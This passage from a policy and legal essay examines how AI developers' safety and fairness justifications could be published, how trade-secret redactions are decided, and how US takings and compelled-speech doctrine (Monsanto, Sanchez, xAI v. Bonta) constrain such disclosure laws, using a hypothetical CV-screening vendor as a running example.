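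### Different versions for different readers

A law could also require several versions of the same justification. For the CV vendor they might look like this:

- The public version is two pages long. It gives the product's purpose, the error rates by age and sex, the vendor's reason for accepting the gap, and instructions for requesting a human review.
- Researchers get the test method, the make-up of the 900,000 training applications, the full results and the weaknesses the vendor knows about.
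- The regulator gets everything, including the names of the 40 employers and the technical design.

Parts of this design already exist in the EU code's summaries of model reports and in the summaries that makers of some medical devices publish. Its main advantage is that the vendor can withhold the few details that need protection and publish the rest.

Anthropic's policy divides readers into more groups. The public gets a redacted report, all regular staff get a version with minimal redactions, and the board and at least 200 employees get the full text. The company discloses each redaction in the public version and tries to give a brief reason. Showing the full text to so many employees is a useful safeguard, because any of them could object if the public version gave a false impression.

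Outside reviewers also get the full text or something close to it, and comment publicly on whether the redactions are fair. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance. But Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a report covers models above a high capability threshold and the redactions keep readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic largely decides whether these conditions are met. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review, but had not done so when the August report came out, according to The Next Web.

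Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review the August draft and published the model's criticisms. One was that the company had removed an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without the incident. This shows the limits of review by a party that has no power to require changes. A company's own model is also not the independent reviewer that Greenblatt has in mind.

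When a justification has several versions, the short one can also become more reassuring than the long one, as happened in August with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. The regulator, which has every version, could check for this by comparing them.

Someone also has to decide who counts as a researcher. Greenblatt suggests admission rules for groups that want to review a nearly unredacted report. A group might put down a large deposit, collect signatures or have a government appoint it. It would also have to show it could keep secrets, and its members might have to promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. These rules suit a file full of valuable training methods. They would be excessive for the vendor's test method, which a union or a journalist might want to read, so the vendor could publish its middle version.

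A public version also has to be short enough for the public to read. Zvi, who reads these documents for a living, complains of having to get through 186 pages every few months, so an applicant or a legislator is unlikely to read that much.

### Anthropic's proposal for a law

In July 2025, before California passed SB 53, Anthropic proposed a law requiring companies to publish less than a justification. It would apply only to the largest developers, with suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. These developers would publish a safety framework and, whenever they deployed a model, a system card, and could redact sensitive passages in both. Anthropic wanted the rules to stay flexible because methods for testing models go out of date within months. It also pointed out that a law would prevent companies from withdrawing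 their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful.

The developer would have to certify publicly that it was following its own framework, rather than argue that a model was safe enough, and lying in the certification would be illegal. Without these rules, a company that ignores its framework may only look bad, because the framework just states its intentions, but the certification would be a factual claim that a prosecutor could test. The rule against lying would also help employees. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who knew that the company had skipped a promised test could report a false certification and not just a broken promise.

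Self-certification is limited because the company both writes the framework and judges whether it has complied. The vaguer the framework, the easier it is to certify compliance honestly. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics read the same framework differently, and OpenAI could presumably have certified compliance under its own reading in good faith. A rule against lying also doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's February rating, which was wrong because the company had overlooked its feedback platforms.

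### The options compared

| Option | What the author claims | Who reads it | When | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published justification statement | The system meets set requirements | Anyone | Before release | Some secrets, or the evidence that redactions remove; perhaps some frankness |
| Confidential justification statement | The system meets set requirements | Regulator or vetted assessors | Before release | The public's chance to contest it, and to judge the regulator |
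| Published summary | The system meets set requirements, in brief | Anyone | Before release | Most of the evidence for the claim |
| Risk report | This is the evidence for and against danger | Anyone, with redactions; outside reviewers see more | At intervals, and when capabilities jump | A check before each release, and a clear pass or fail |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | The company follows its framework, and tests gave these results | Anyone, with redactions | Framework in advance; system card at deployment | The argument that the remaining risk is acceptable; an outside check |
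| Layered statement | The system meets set requirements, in three levels of detail | Public, researchers and regulator, each with their own version | Before release, with updates | Simplicity; outsiders must trust that the versions agree |

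## How much of a justification is a trade secret, and who decides

Most people on both sides of the publication debate accept that a developer may keep its trade secrets out of a public document, but they disagree about how much of a justification that would remove. The legal definition of a trade secret is broad and leaves many doubtful cases, so the amount removed depends heavily on whether the developer or someone else applies the definition.

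### What passes the legal test

Under US law, information is a trade secret only if the company has kept it secret, for example with confidentiality agreements, and the secrecy gives it commercial value. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that virtually any information can qualify, including research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and the mere fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability. A rival that learned of the capability would know it was achievable and could assign its own researchers to it.

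The parts of a justification statement do not all fare equally well under this test:

- Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, pass easily unless the developer has released them. A justification hardly ever needs to include them.
- Data-selection methods often pass, since a rival could apply the same filter to its own data. The general statement that a developer filtered its data probably does not.
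- Test procedures can pass, because methods and processes are typical trade secrets. A developer that uses a well-known public test has nothing to claim.
- Test results usually have a weak claim. A rival can't improve its product by knowing how often someone else's fails. A result that reveals an unannounced capability is an exception.
- Thresholds stop being secret once a developer publishes them in its safety framework, as many frontier developers have.
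- Remaining risk also has a weak claim. A competitor might quote an admission of risk to customers, but the damage would then come from buyers learning about the product, and not from a rival copying it.

The parts that outsiders most want to read therefore tend to have the weakest claims to secrecy. Test procedures are a harder case, because outsiders need them to interpret the results, but they may also be trade secrets. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which any competitor could reproduce from a one-line description. The developer could then lawfully black out the whole procedure.

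Some scholars who take AI secrets seriously still see room for disclosure. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, Villasenor would let designers own secrets in algorithms whose workings they can't explain, but he argues against defining trade secrets as broadly as possible. In *Trade Secrets with Secrets*, Levine contrasts AI with the chemical formulas used in fracking. Information about how a developer built an AI system does not necessarily reveal the system's inner workings.

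### xAI's claim in court

xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013, California's training data law, shows how a trade secret claim can fail when the company has to prove it. The law requires a "high-level summary" of the data, including its sources, and has no exemption for trade secrets. xAI argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*) and listed the precautions it takes to protect them.

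In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that he accepted training data could hypothetically be a trade secret, but said xAI had not shown that its own data were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The ruling was early and based on thin evidence, and xAI has appealed. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) notes that the judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win.

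OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. Hattingh (2026) argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it would be highly unusual for an xAI summary with about as much detail to contain a trade secret. A developer with a new way to filter data can reveal that it filters data without revealing how. He adds that companies can claim specific details as trade secrets more easily than general descriptions, because competitors can copy the details directly. But experts also need specific details to check a justification.

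xAI had to persuade a judge because AB 2013 gave it no right to redact. Under SB 53, a developer with an equally vague claim could black out the passage and publish the rest.

### When secrecy rewards innovation

Under the legal test, information can be a trade secret whether or not the public gains anything from the secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg say trade secrets are usually protected to stop competitors from stealing them and to encourage innovation. Only the second reason applies when a law requires a company to publish, because a competitor that reads the published document has not stolen it. Secrecy encourages innovation by keeping competitors from copying research for free, which economists call free-riding, and by giving a company time to earn back what it spent.

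By that reasoning, secrecy benefits society only where a company could not recover its costs without it, and companies often could. The first company to sell a product may keep its lead, and patents and copyright protect some kinds of work. A government that commissions a custom system has normally paid the contractor to develop it. The CV vendor has a better claim to secrecy than such a contractor, because it sells the same product to many employers and has to recover its costs from sales.

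Trade secret protection also tends to end over time. Competitors may lawfully reverse engineer a product or invent the same thing independently, and the law assumes that the time this takes roughly matches what the invention cost. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this limit often fails for systems that make decisions about people. A competitor can't buy the vendor's rankings and study them, because they are scattered among thousands of applicants and many employers. It can't easily get similar training data either. If the vendor acquired its 900,000 applications cheaply, as a by-product of other business with employers, it would get long protection for a small investment.

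Markets reward good products only if buyers can recognise them. Employers can't judge hiring software well, since they never find out how the people they didn't interview would have performed. An employer with plenty of good applicants also loses little when the software screens out some of them. A vendor can therefore do well with a mediocre product, and secrecy makes this easier.

Cofone and Strandburg therefore judge a company's claim to secrecy partly by how well its system works. An accurate system that treats all groups alike has the strongest claim, because it probably took real investment and competitors would want to copy it. A system that is often wrong has almost no claim, and they call it "almost perverse" to offer secrecy as a reward for creating one. Systems in between are the hardest to judge. If such a system makes more mistakes about a disadvantaged group, they would put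 disclosure ahead of secrecy and, if necessary, find the developer another way to recover its costs. The CV vendor's product probably belongs in this middle group, given how much worse it treats older applicants.

Even a company with an excellent system could disclose a lot about it. Cofone and Strandburg imagine that Amazon had an infallible model for finding the best engineers. They think Amazon might reasonably hide the model's inner workings from Google and Meta, but could hardly object to disclosing where the data came from and what the model had learned to predict. xAI would presumably object to disclosing its data sources.

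Their rule for poor systems is slightly too simple. A company can spend heavily on an approach that fails, and a rival would save money by learning about the failure. Hattingh counts knowledge of such failures as a possible trade secret. But the public usually gains when companies don't repeat each other's mistakes, so the first company's loss is a weak reason to keep the failure secret.

A developer might also say that it doesn't know its error rates, perhaps because nobody recorded how the rejected applicants would have done. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a company without even an estimate has failed a minimum standard for making important decisions about people. Such a company can still report how many people in each group the system accepts or rejects. This reply works well for hiring tools, where a vendor can pay recruiters to grade a sample, but less well for the catastrophic risks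 of frontier models, because there is no record of errors for an event that has never happened. The public then has no easily obtained figure to help it judge whether a company is protecting valuable work or hiding poor work.

### Hattingh's override and review

Hattingh's 2025 article examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would make frontier developers publish safety frameworks but let them redact trade secrets. He feared that a developer could lawfully redact so much that nobody outside the company could judge its model's risks. He also expected developers to redact information that may not be a trade secret, because the bills treated redactions as valid and gave no way to challenge them.

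The bills did contain some checks. Developers had to describe and justify their redactions, but no rule defined a good enough reason. In every state except California, the attorney general could ask for the full text, but nothing required the attorney general to ask or explained what would happen next. Illinois and Michigan also required a yearly outside audit. Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer, with a much broader job, would have the interest or expertise to settle a borderline claim.

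His most important proposal is a public-interest override. A developer could not redact a trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks from a model or about how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact it to protect public safety or national security. Lawmakers could add fixed rules, for example that model weights always stay exempt, or that developers must describe their safety tests well enough for readers to judge whether the tests are adequate.

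Hattingh thinks this would burden developers very little. Unless someone contests a redaction, the override matters only when the developer itself concludes that the public needs the information, that it can't convey it without giving up the secret, and that no other ground for redaction applies. That shows how little the override might achieve alone, since few companies would reach all those conclusions against their own interest. He therefore adds a review:

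1. The developer sends its proposed redactions to the attorney general, with its reasons.
2. The attorney general compares them with the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer gets a hearing and can suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

A state could make review of trade secret claims optional or compulsory, decide how much the developer has to prove, or give the job to an independent body. A California rule on risk management plans for hazardous sites, which the City of Petaluma includes in its online code, already requires the local agency to check trade secret claims and separate substantiated secrets from what the public may read.

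Hattingh wants the override in the law from the start, partly because companies that have come to rely on secrecy may later have a constitutional claim against losing it. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, expect such exceptions to create uncertainty, cover too much and work poorly. They would rather involve third parties in deciding what the public needs to know. "Reasonably inform" is indeed uncertain, since it could mean a paragraph to one official and a whole appendix to another. But an exemption for trade secrets is uncertain too, and at present the developer settles every doubtful case. Keller and Aplin's idea could be combined with Hattingh's review by letting a union or a research group comment on a redaction before the attorney general decides.

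A more serious gap in Hattingh's proposal is that it would let officials contest claims of trade secrecy but leave public safety as a separate ground for redaction. When Anthropic cut evidence from METR's report on automated research, it said the information could speed up other AI developers. A company could call that a safety reason as easily as a commercial one. Unless the review covered every ground for redaction, developers could avoid it by citing safety instead of trade secrecy.

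The override also can't restore what the developer never wrote. Developers would keep considerable freedom over what goes into a safety framework and how they word it, so a cautious lawyer could leave out a sensitive test instead of redacting it. The law would have more effect on justification statements if it listed the entries each one must contain.

### The laws as enacted

California enacted SB 53 two weeks after Hattingh's article came out, and both of his main criticisms still apply. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, with no exception for information the public needs. The redaction provision does not set up a review or give the attorney general a right to the full text.

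The attorney general might still be able to challenge a redaction. Redactions have to be necessary, so a developer that hides an embarrassing figure without good reason has arguably not published what the law requires. A heavily redacted report could also break the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A court could then examine the full text, which the developer has to keep. But the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem in a passage that only the company can read.

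Hattingh wrote in 2026 that New York's RAISE Act also exempts trade secrets. The outside auditors in Illinois may catch a plainly unjustified redaction, but Hattingh's doubt about borderline claims still seems sound, because settling one requires evidence and argument from both sides.

EU law leaves more room for the public interest, at least on paper. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets subject to the EU's trade secrets directive, which permits some disclosures in the public interest (Margoni and King, 2026). This limits the files' confidentiality but gives applicants no right to read them. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for not separating public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. This distinction matters because competitors might exploit a published file but can't read one that a regulator must legally keep secret. Trade secrecy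 is therefore at most a reason to withhold a justification from the public, and a poor reason to withhold it from the authorities.

### The CV vendor's statement under two rules

Suppose a state required the CV vendor to publish its justification statement and copied SB 53's rule on redactions, so that the vendor decided what counted as a trade secret. A second version of the rule would add Hattingh's review and an override, reworded to cover discrimination instead of catastrophes. Each of the six entries stands for a longer section of the vendor's file, and the regulator gets the whole file under both versions.

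| Entry | The company decides | Override and review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Publish | Publish |
| 2. Training data | Publish in summary | Publish in summary |
| 3. Error rates by group | Regulator only | Publish |
| 4. Test method | Regulator only | Publish in summary |
| 5. Safeguards | Publish in summary | Publish |
| 6. Remaining risk | Publish in summary | Publish |

The purpose is no secret, because the vendor advertises it to employers.

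If a vendor could choose what to publish about its training data, it might say only that it used past applications to large employers. Under the override, it would also have to publish the number of applications, the years they covered, the share from older applicants and that the system learned from employers' past choices of whom to interview. The last detail matters because a system can learn recruiters' prejudices. Cofone and Strandburg recount that Amazon built a CV-screening tool from its own hiring records and that it disadvantaged women. The vendor could still disclose the names of the 40 employers only to the regulator.

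The vendor could withhold the error rates by claiming that rivals would use them against it in sales talks. This claim is weak, and the attorney general could reject it on review without using the override, because the figures probably fail the ordinary test for a trade secret.

The override makes a difference for the test method. A procedure can be a genuine trade secret, and the vendor might have worked hard on its instructions for grading applications. Under the override, the vendor would publish how many recruiters graded how many applications, and whether the system had processed those applications before. It would give the grading instructions and the 5,000 graded applications only to the regulator.

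The vendor might prefer to say only that people oversee the system when describing its safeguards. Under the override, it would publish the random checks, the recalculation every three months and the right to a human review, which is of little use to applicants who don't know about it. It could withhold security settings to protect against attackers.

The company's version might cover the remaining risk in one sentence stating that the vendor has assessed it and finds it acceptable. The other version would disclose that older applicants do worse and give the vendor's reason for accepting this, with the figures for recruiters working alone.

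The 57-year-old applicant could learn from the company's version that software ranks applications, that it was trained on earlier ones, and that people check some of the results. She could object to ranking people this way, but she could not tell whether the system treats people her age worse or whether the vendor had tested for that properly. She would see a note that the vendor had withheld two entries as trade secrets, and a journalist could at least ask why.

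With the override, she could see that a well-qualified person her age is 1.6 times as likely as a younger one to land in the bottom half. She or her lawyer could use that figure in a complaint. A statistician could ask how many of the 5,000 test applications came from well-qualified older people. If there were only 200, the 16% would represent 32 people, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 22%. The attorney general could require the vendor to add the number of applications from that group without exposing any secret.

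A reader could also question the comparison with recruiters. The vendor says recruiters passed over 22% of well-qualified older applicants, but it gives no figure for younger ones. If that figure was 20%, the gap between the groups was two percentage points with recruiters and six with the software, even though the software passed over fewer well-qualified applicants in both groups. The vendor might have a good answer, but someone who had only the company's version wouldn't know to ask.

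## What US courts let a state make companies publish

If a state adopted Hattingh's override and made the CV vendor publish its error rates and a description of its test method, the vendor could challenge the law on two constitutional grounds. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government has to pay for private property it takes, and a trade secret can count as property. The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. Recent rulings suggest that free speech is the bigger obstacle, although much of the argument about AI disclosure concerns secrets.

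### Pesticide data and a promise of secrecy

The leading case on trade secrets as property is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company has to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit research on its effects on people and the environment. Monsanto, which said it had spent more than $23.6 million on this research, objected when Congress allowed the agency to publish the data and use them to assess rivals' products.

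The Court agreed that such data could be Monsanto's property, since a secret loses its value once competitors can read it. But the government does not commit a taking every time it reveals a secret. The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning that it had spent money in reliance on a belief that the law gave it good grounds to hold. Congress had changed the law twice, so the answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data:

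- Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not promise to keep the data secret. Monsanto had nothing firm to rely on, so it had no claim.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, companies could mark their trade secrets, and the law prohibited the agency from disclosing them. Monsanto had relied on an explicit promise, and breaking it would be a taking.
- From October 1978, the law warned companies that the agency could publish most health and safety data. Monsanto knew the terms when it applied to register a product, so it again had no claim.

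The Court also held that Monsanto should seek compensation rather than an order stopping the agency. A state that loses a takings case may therefore still be able to publish the information if it pays the company, although compensation for a valuable AI secret could be enormous.

### Cigarette recipes

In 1996, Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity. Officials could publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston blocked the law as a taking of private property.

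The tobacco companies won, although on a simple reading of Monsanto they should have lost, because they knew about the law and could have stopped selling cigarettes in Massachusetts. The judges who sided with them did not agree on all the reasons. The lead opinion stressed that Monsanto had received something valuable for its data, the registration of a dangerous product. Massachusetts offered the tobacco companies only the chance to go on selling a product that was already legal. It also proposed to destroy the value of their recipes without having to show that publishing them would improve anyone's health.

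The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2015 in Horne v. Department of Agriculture. The government can regulate the sale of raisins, but it can't treat permission to sell them as a special benefit and demand property in exchange. The Court said Monsanto was different because it involved hazardous products.

Pesticides are a better comparison than raisins for a frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon, though an AI developer would prefer the comparison with raisins. The CV vendor's product is harder to classify, because it can make people miss out on jobs but isn't hazardous in the ordinary sense. The licensing regime that Malgieri and Pasquale propose would put a state in a stronger position, since a developer would get official approval in return for its justification. But a state can't avoid Horne just by banning an ordinary product and then allowing it in exchange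 for a justification.

### Why the first AI laws matter

Because the test depends on what a company could reasonably expect, today's AI laws will affect later lawsuits. If California withdrew frontier developers' right to redact trade secrets, the developers could compare their position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. This is partly why Hattingh wants an override from the start.

The risk is greatest for documents that developers wrote under the old rule. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after the 1978 change, even though the law had promised secrecy for the six years before it. A state could therefore apply a new rule more safely to models released after the rule took effect. It should also avoid telling developers that their secrets will be protected permanently.

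Hattingh's override has some support from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Oregon makes drug companies report information about their prices, and officials can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), the court rejected the industry's claim that this exception was an unconstitutional taking. PhRMA (2026), the trade association that brought the case, asked the Supreme Court to review it. The ruling does not guarantee that an AI override would survive, because the drug industry is accustomed to close regulation and a company might still win compensation if Oregon published its secret.

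### Facts, opinions and compelled speech

In a compelled-speech case, much depends on how strictly the judges examine the law. They choose among three tests:

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own goods or services | The duty reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome |
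| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other speech, if the state dictates the content | The duty serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |

The lenient test takes its name from Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The advertisement did not mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that information, reasoning that a business has only a minimal interest in withholding plain facts about its services.

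The Court limited this test in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply Zauderer because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is controversial. The Court also ruled against a requirement that unlicensed centres disclose that they had no licence, even though this was a true statement about themselves. California had identified only a hypothetical problem, and a centre might have to print the notice in as many as 13 languages in every advertisement. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

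A warning can also fail because scientists disagree about it. California wanted a cancer warning on products containing glyphosate, a common weedkiller. An international agency considered glyphosate a probable cause of cancer, but the US Environmental Protection Agency did not. In *NAWG v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit majority applied intermediate scrutiny and rejected the warning, partly because California could have publicised its view itself without making sellers do it. Courts can also block labels that seem more factual. Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment* reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked New Mexico from requiring a label on products made with PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals.

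### The ruling on California's climate laws

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez. The case is especially useful for judging AI laws because one law required companies to report numbers and the other required them to report an assessment of risk.

SB 253 covers companies with annual revenue above $1 billion and divides their greenhouse gas emissions into three groups. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from others in its value chain, such as suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate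 disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce asked District Judge Otis Wright to suspend both laws while their lawsuit continued. He refused in August 2025. He considered all three kinds of emissions figures factual and uncontroversial. As Alston & Bird (2025) report, he reasoned that a figure doesn't become controversial just because it makes some people think less of the company. He found the risk reports harder to judge, because an assessment of risk is speculative by nature. Latham & Watkins explain that he therefore applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 261, which he also left in force.

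The Ninth Circuit disagreed with much of this. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. The majority let California keep requiring Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures, which it treated as commercial speech although they don't advertise anything. It compared the figures to "product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may be a sign of lower returns for investors. It also noted that no company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

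These figures passed intermediate scrutiny, so the majority did not decide whether the easier Zauderer test applied. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court accepted studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by roughly 7% to 8%. California also argued that the law prevented misleading claims about companies' environmental records. The court rejected that argument because the state had not shown that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people.

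The majority, however, applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3 reporting, because it held that a company's figures about other people's conduct were not closely enough connected to its own operations to count as commercial speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the requirement probably fails. A company would have to collect data from its suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court thought neither would be accurate enough to justify forcing the company to publish. California could instead encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. The state also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduced emissions.

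All of SB 261 probably fails. The court objected that companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and then judge how climate change should affect their business plans. It called such statements "subjective ideological assessments". California could instead have offered incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

Direct regulation can count as less restrictive than a reporting requirement because it doesn't make companies say anything, even though a limit on emissions would cost most companies far more than a report. By the same reasoning, a state might find it easier to prohibit a hiring tool with a large gap between age groups than to make its vendor publish an argument that the gap is acceptable.

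The ruling is preliminary. The district court still has to decide whether the laws are constitutional and whether SB 253 can operate without its Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, WilmerHale warns, the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements could fall as well. The full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court may also reconsider the ruling.

### Emissions figure or risk report?

Most of the CV vendor's justification statement resembles an emissions figure. The vendor can describe its product's purpose, training data and safeguards without expressing an opinion. The error rates of 10% and 16% measure its product's past performance. They also matter to employers deciding whether to buy, so they are at least as closely connected to a sale as emissions are to an investment.

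The vendor would object mainly to the sixth entry, where it argues that the remaining gap is tolerable. A vendor forced to publish that argument has to take a position on a politically disputed question, how fairly employers should treat older applicants, and predict that the product will do no worse in future. Supporters of a publication duty could reply that the vendor chooses its own reasons, but companies would also have written their own risk reports under SB 261.

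The vendor could extend this objection to the whole document, because a state that dictates the headings of a justification also dictates which values the vendor must discuss. "Appropriateness", one of Malgieri and Pasquale's requirements, would be particularly easy to attack. Even an error rate depends on someone's judgment of which applicants were well qualified.

States have a good reply to the broader objection. Emissions accounting also involves assumptions, yet the Ninth Circuit treated the figures as factual. A state could also argue that the sixth entry is less ideological than SB 261's reports, because the vendor measures its product against discrimination law rather than its own view of how the world is changing. An employer may be liable for discriminating, so the vendor's reasons are directly relevant to its decision to buy. Public companies have long had to describe the main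 risks to their business in securities filings, which also requires judgments about the future.

The UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice made the related argument in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae* that the climate reports were factual, but the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that the judges had already focused at the January hearing on the difference between standardised data and a narrative that depends on judgment. So in the western states, a carefully drafted duty to publish the first five entries would probably survive, but a duty to publish the sixth could well be struck down.

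Frontier models make the state's task harder in one respect. A developer can report how often a model answered dangerous questions, but a claim that the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe is a prediction. Criminals misusing the model would often cause the harm, and the developer could compare their conduct to Scope 3 emissions. Most victims would not be the developer's customers, which weakens the disclosure's connection to a sale. These arguments could threaten SB 53's requirement to summarise catastrophic-risk assessments.

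On the other hand, preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason for disclosure than informing investors. California also has fewer alternatives, because it can't estimate the dangers of a model it has no right to examine. If the state gained the power to require independent tests, as its Government Operations Agency recommended in November, it would understand the risks better but might find it harder to argue that only compelled publication would work.

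A state can't count on avoiding the First Amendment by keeping justifications confidential. Another California law required online businesses to assess whether their services could harm children and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The assessments were not public, but in NetChoice v. Bonta (2024) the Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because businesses had to form and state opinions about which content might harm children. A justification about error rates would involve less judgment about other people's speech, so the ruling doesn't rule out requiring developers to submit one confidentially.

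### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The Ninth Circuit is now considering how these rules apply to AI. AB 2013, California's training data law, took effect on 1 January 2026. The summary it requires covers a dozen topics, including who owns or supplied the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include personal information or copyrighted work, and when the developer collected them. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an illustrator could learn from a summary where a developer got its images and when, but could not search it for a particular drawing.

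xAI sued three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company made three claims:

- California was taking its trade secrets without compensation.
- California was compelling it to speak.
- The law was too vague for a company to know what it had to publish, which would violate the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

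CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from a group that supports the law, objects that xAI claims to own material it got from other people. This does not defeat xAI's first claim, because a company can own a secret in how it selects and combines public material. Judge Jesus Bernal instead found that the claim lacked evidence when he refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He did not think xAI was likely to win on speech or vagueness either, and was not convinced that the information would be useless to consumers. He held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for early relief. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that he did not declare the law constitutional.

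xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between models, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined a brief on the state's side, which S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, nine days after it decided Sanchez, and Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November.

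The judges must follow Sanchez unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court overturns it, and this probably helps California. Most of the summary is facts about how a developer built its own product. xAI doesn't have to say whether training on copyrighted books is right or wrong. The company could object more strongly to the topics that concern other people, such as who owns a dataset and whether copyright protects it. Those can be disputed legal questions, and a developer that downloaded billions of web pages may not know the answers. California would have a stronger case if it accepted general answers, and AB 2013 asks only for a high-level summary.

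### What a trade secret exemption can't protect

If AB 2013 let developers redact trade secrets, xAI would lose most of its takings claim, because it would keep the valuable property. It would still have its speech claim, since a company that objects to compelled speech doesn't have to show that the words are secret or valuable to a competitor. The challengers to SB 261, one of the climate laws, won without proving that it revealed any trade secrets.

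SB 53 is therefore fairly safe from takings claims but not necessarily from speech claims, since a developer can redact a secret test but must still publish a summary of its risk assessment. A state that widened trade-secret exemptions in response to xAI's lawsuit could end up with a law that requires less disclosure and is still open to challenge under the First Amendment.

### Getting files from a federal agency

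If a developer files its justification with a federal agency, a journalist could ask for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court made such requests harder in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, wanted to know how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme, and a grocers' trade group fought to keep the figures secret.

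The act exempts trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information that a company gives the government. For decades, many courts had required proof that publication would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court did not decide whether the government's promise is necessary.

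A federal agency might therefore withhold the CV vendor's error rates even though they would probably not qualify as a trade secret. The vendor would only need to show that it normally keeps them private and perhaps that the agency promised confidentiality. The agency must still release the parts of a document that no exemption covers, but those could reveal little more than the product's purpose. This makes freedom-of-information law a poor substitute for a duty to publish. Congress could fix this by specifying in the statute which parts of a justification the agency must publish. The ruling does not bind state agencies, which follow their own public-records laws.

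### A duty that could survive

Lawmakers can't remove every constitutional risk, particularly while Sanchez and xAI's case are unfinished. They could improve a publication duty's chances in several ways:

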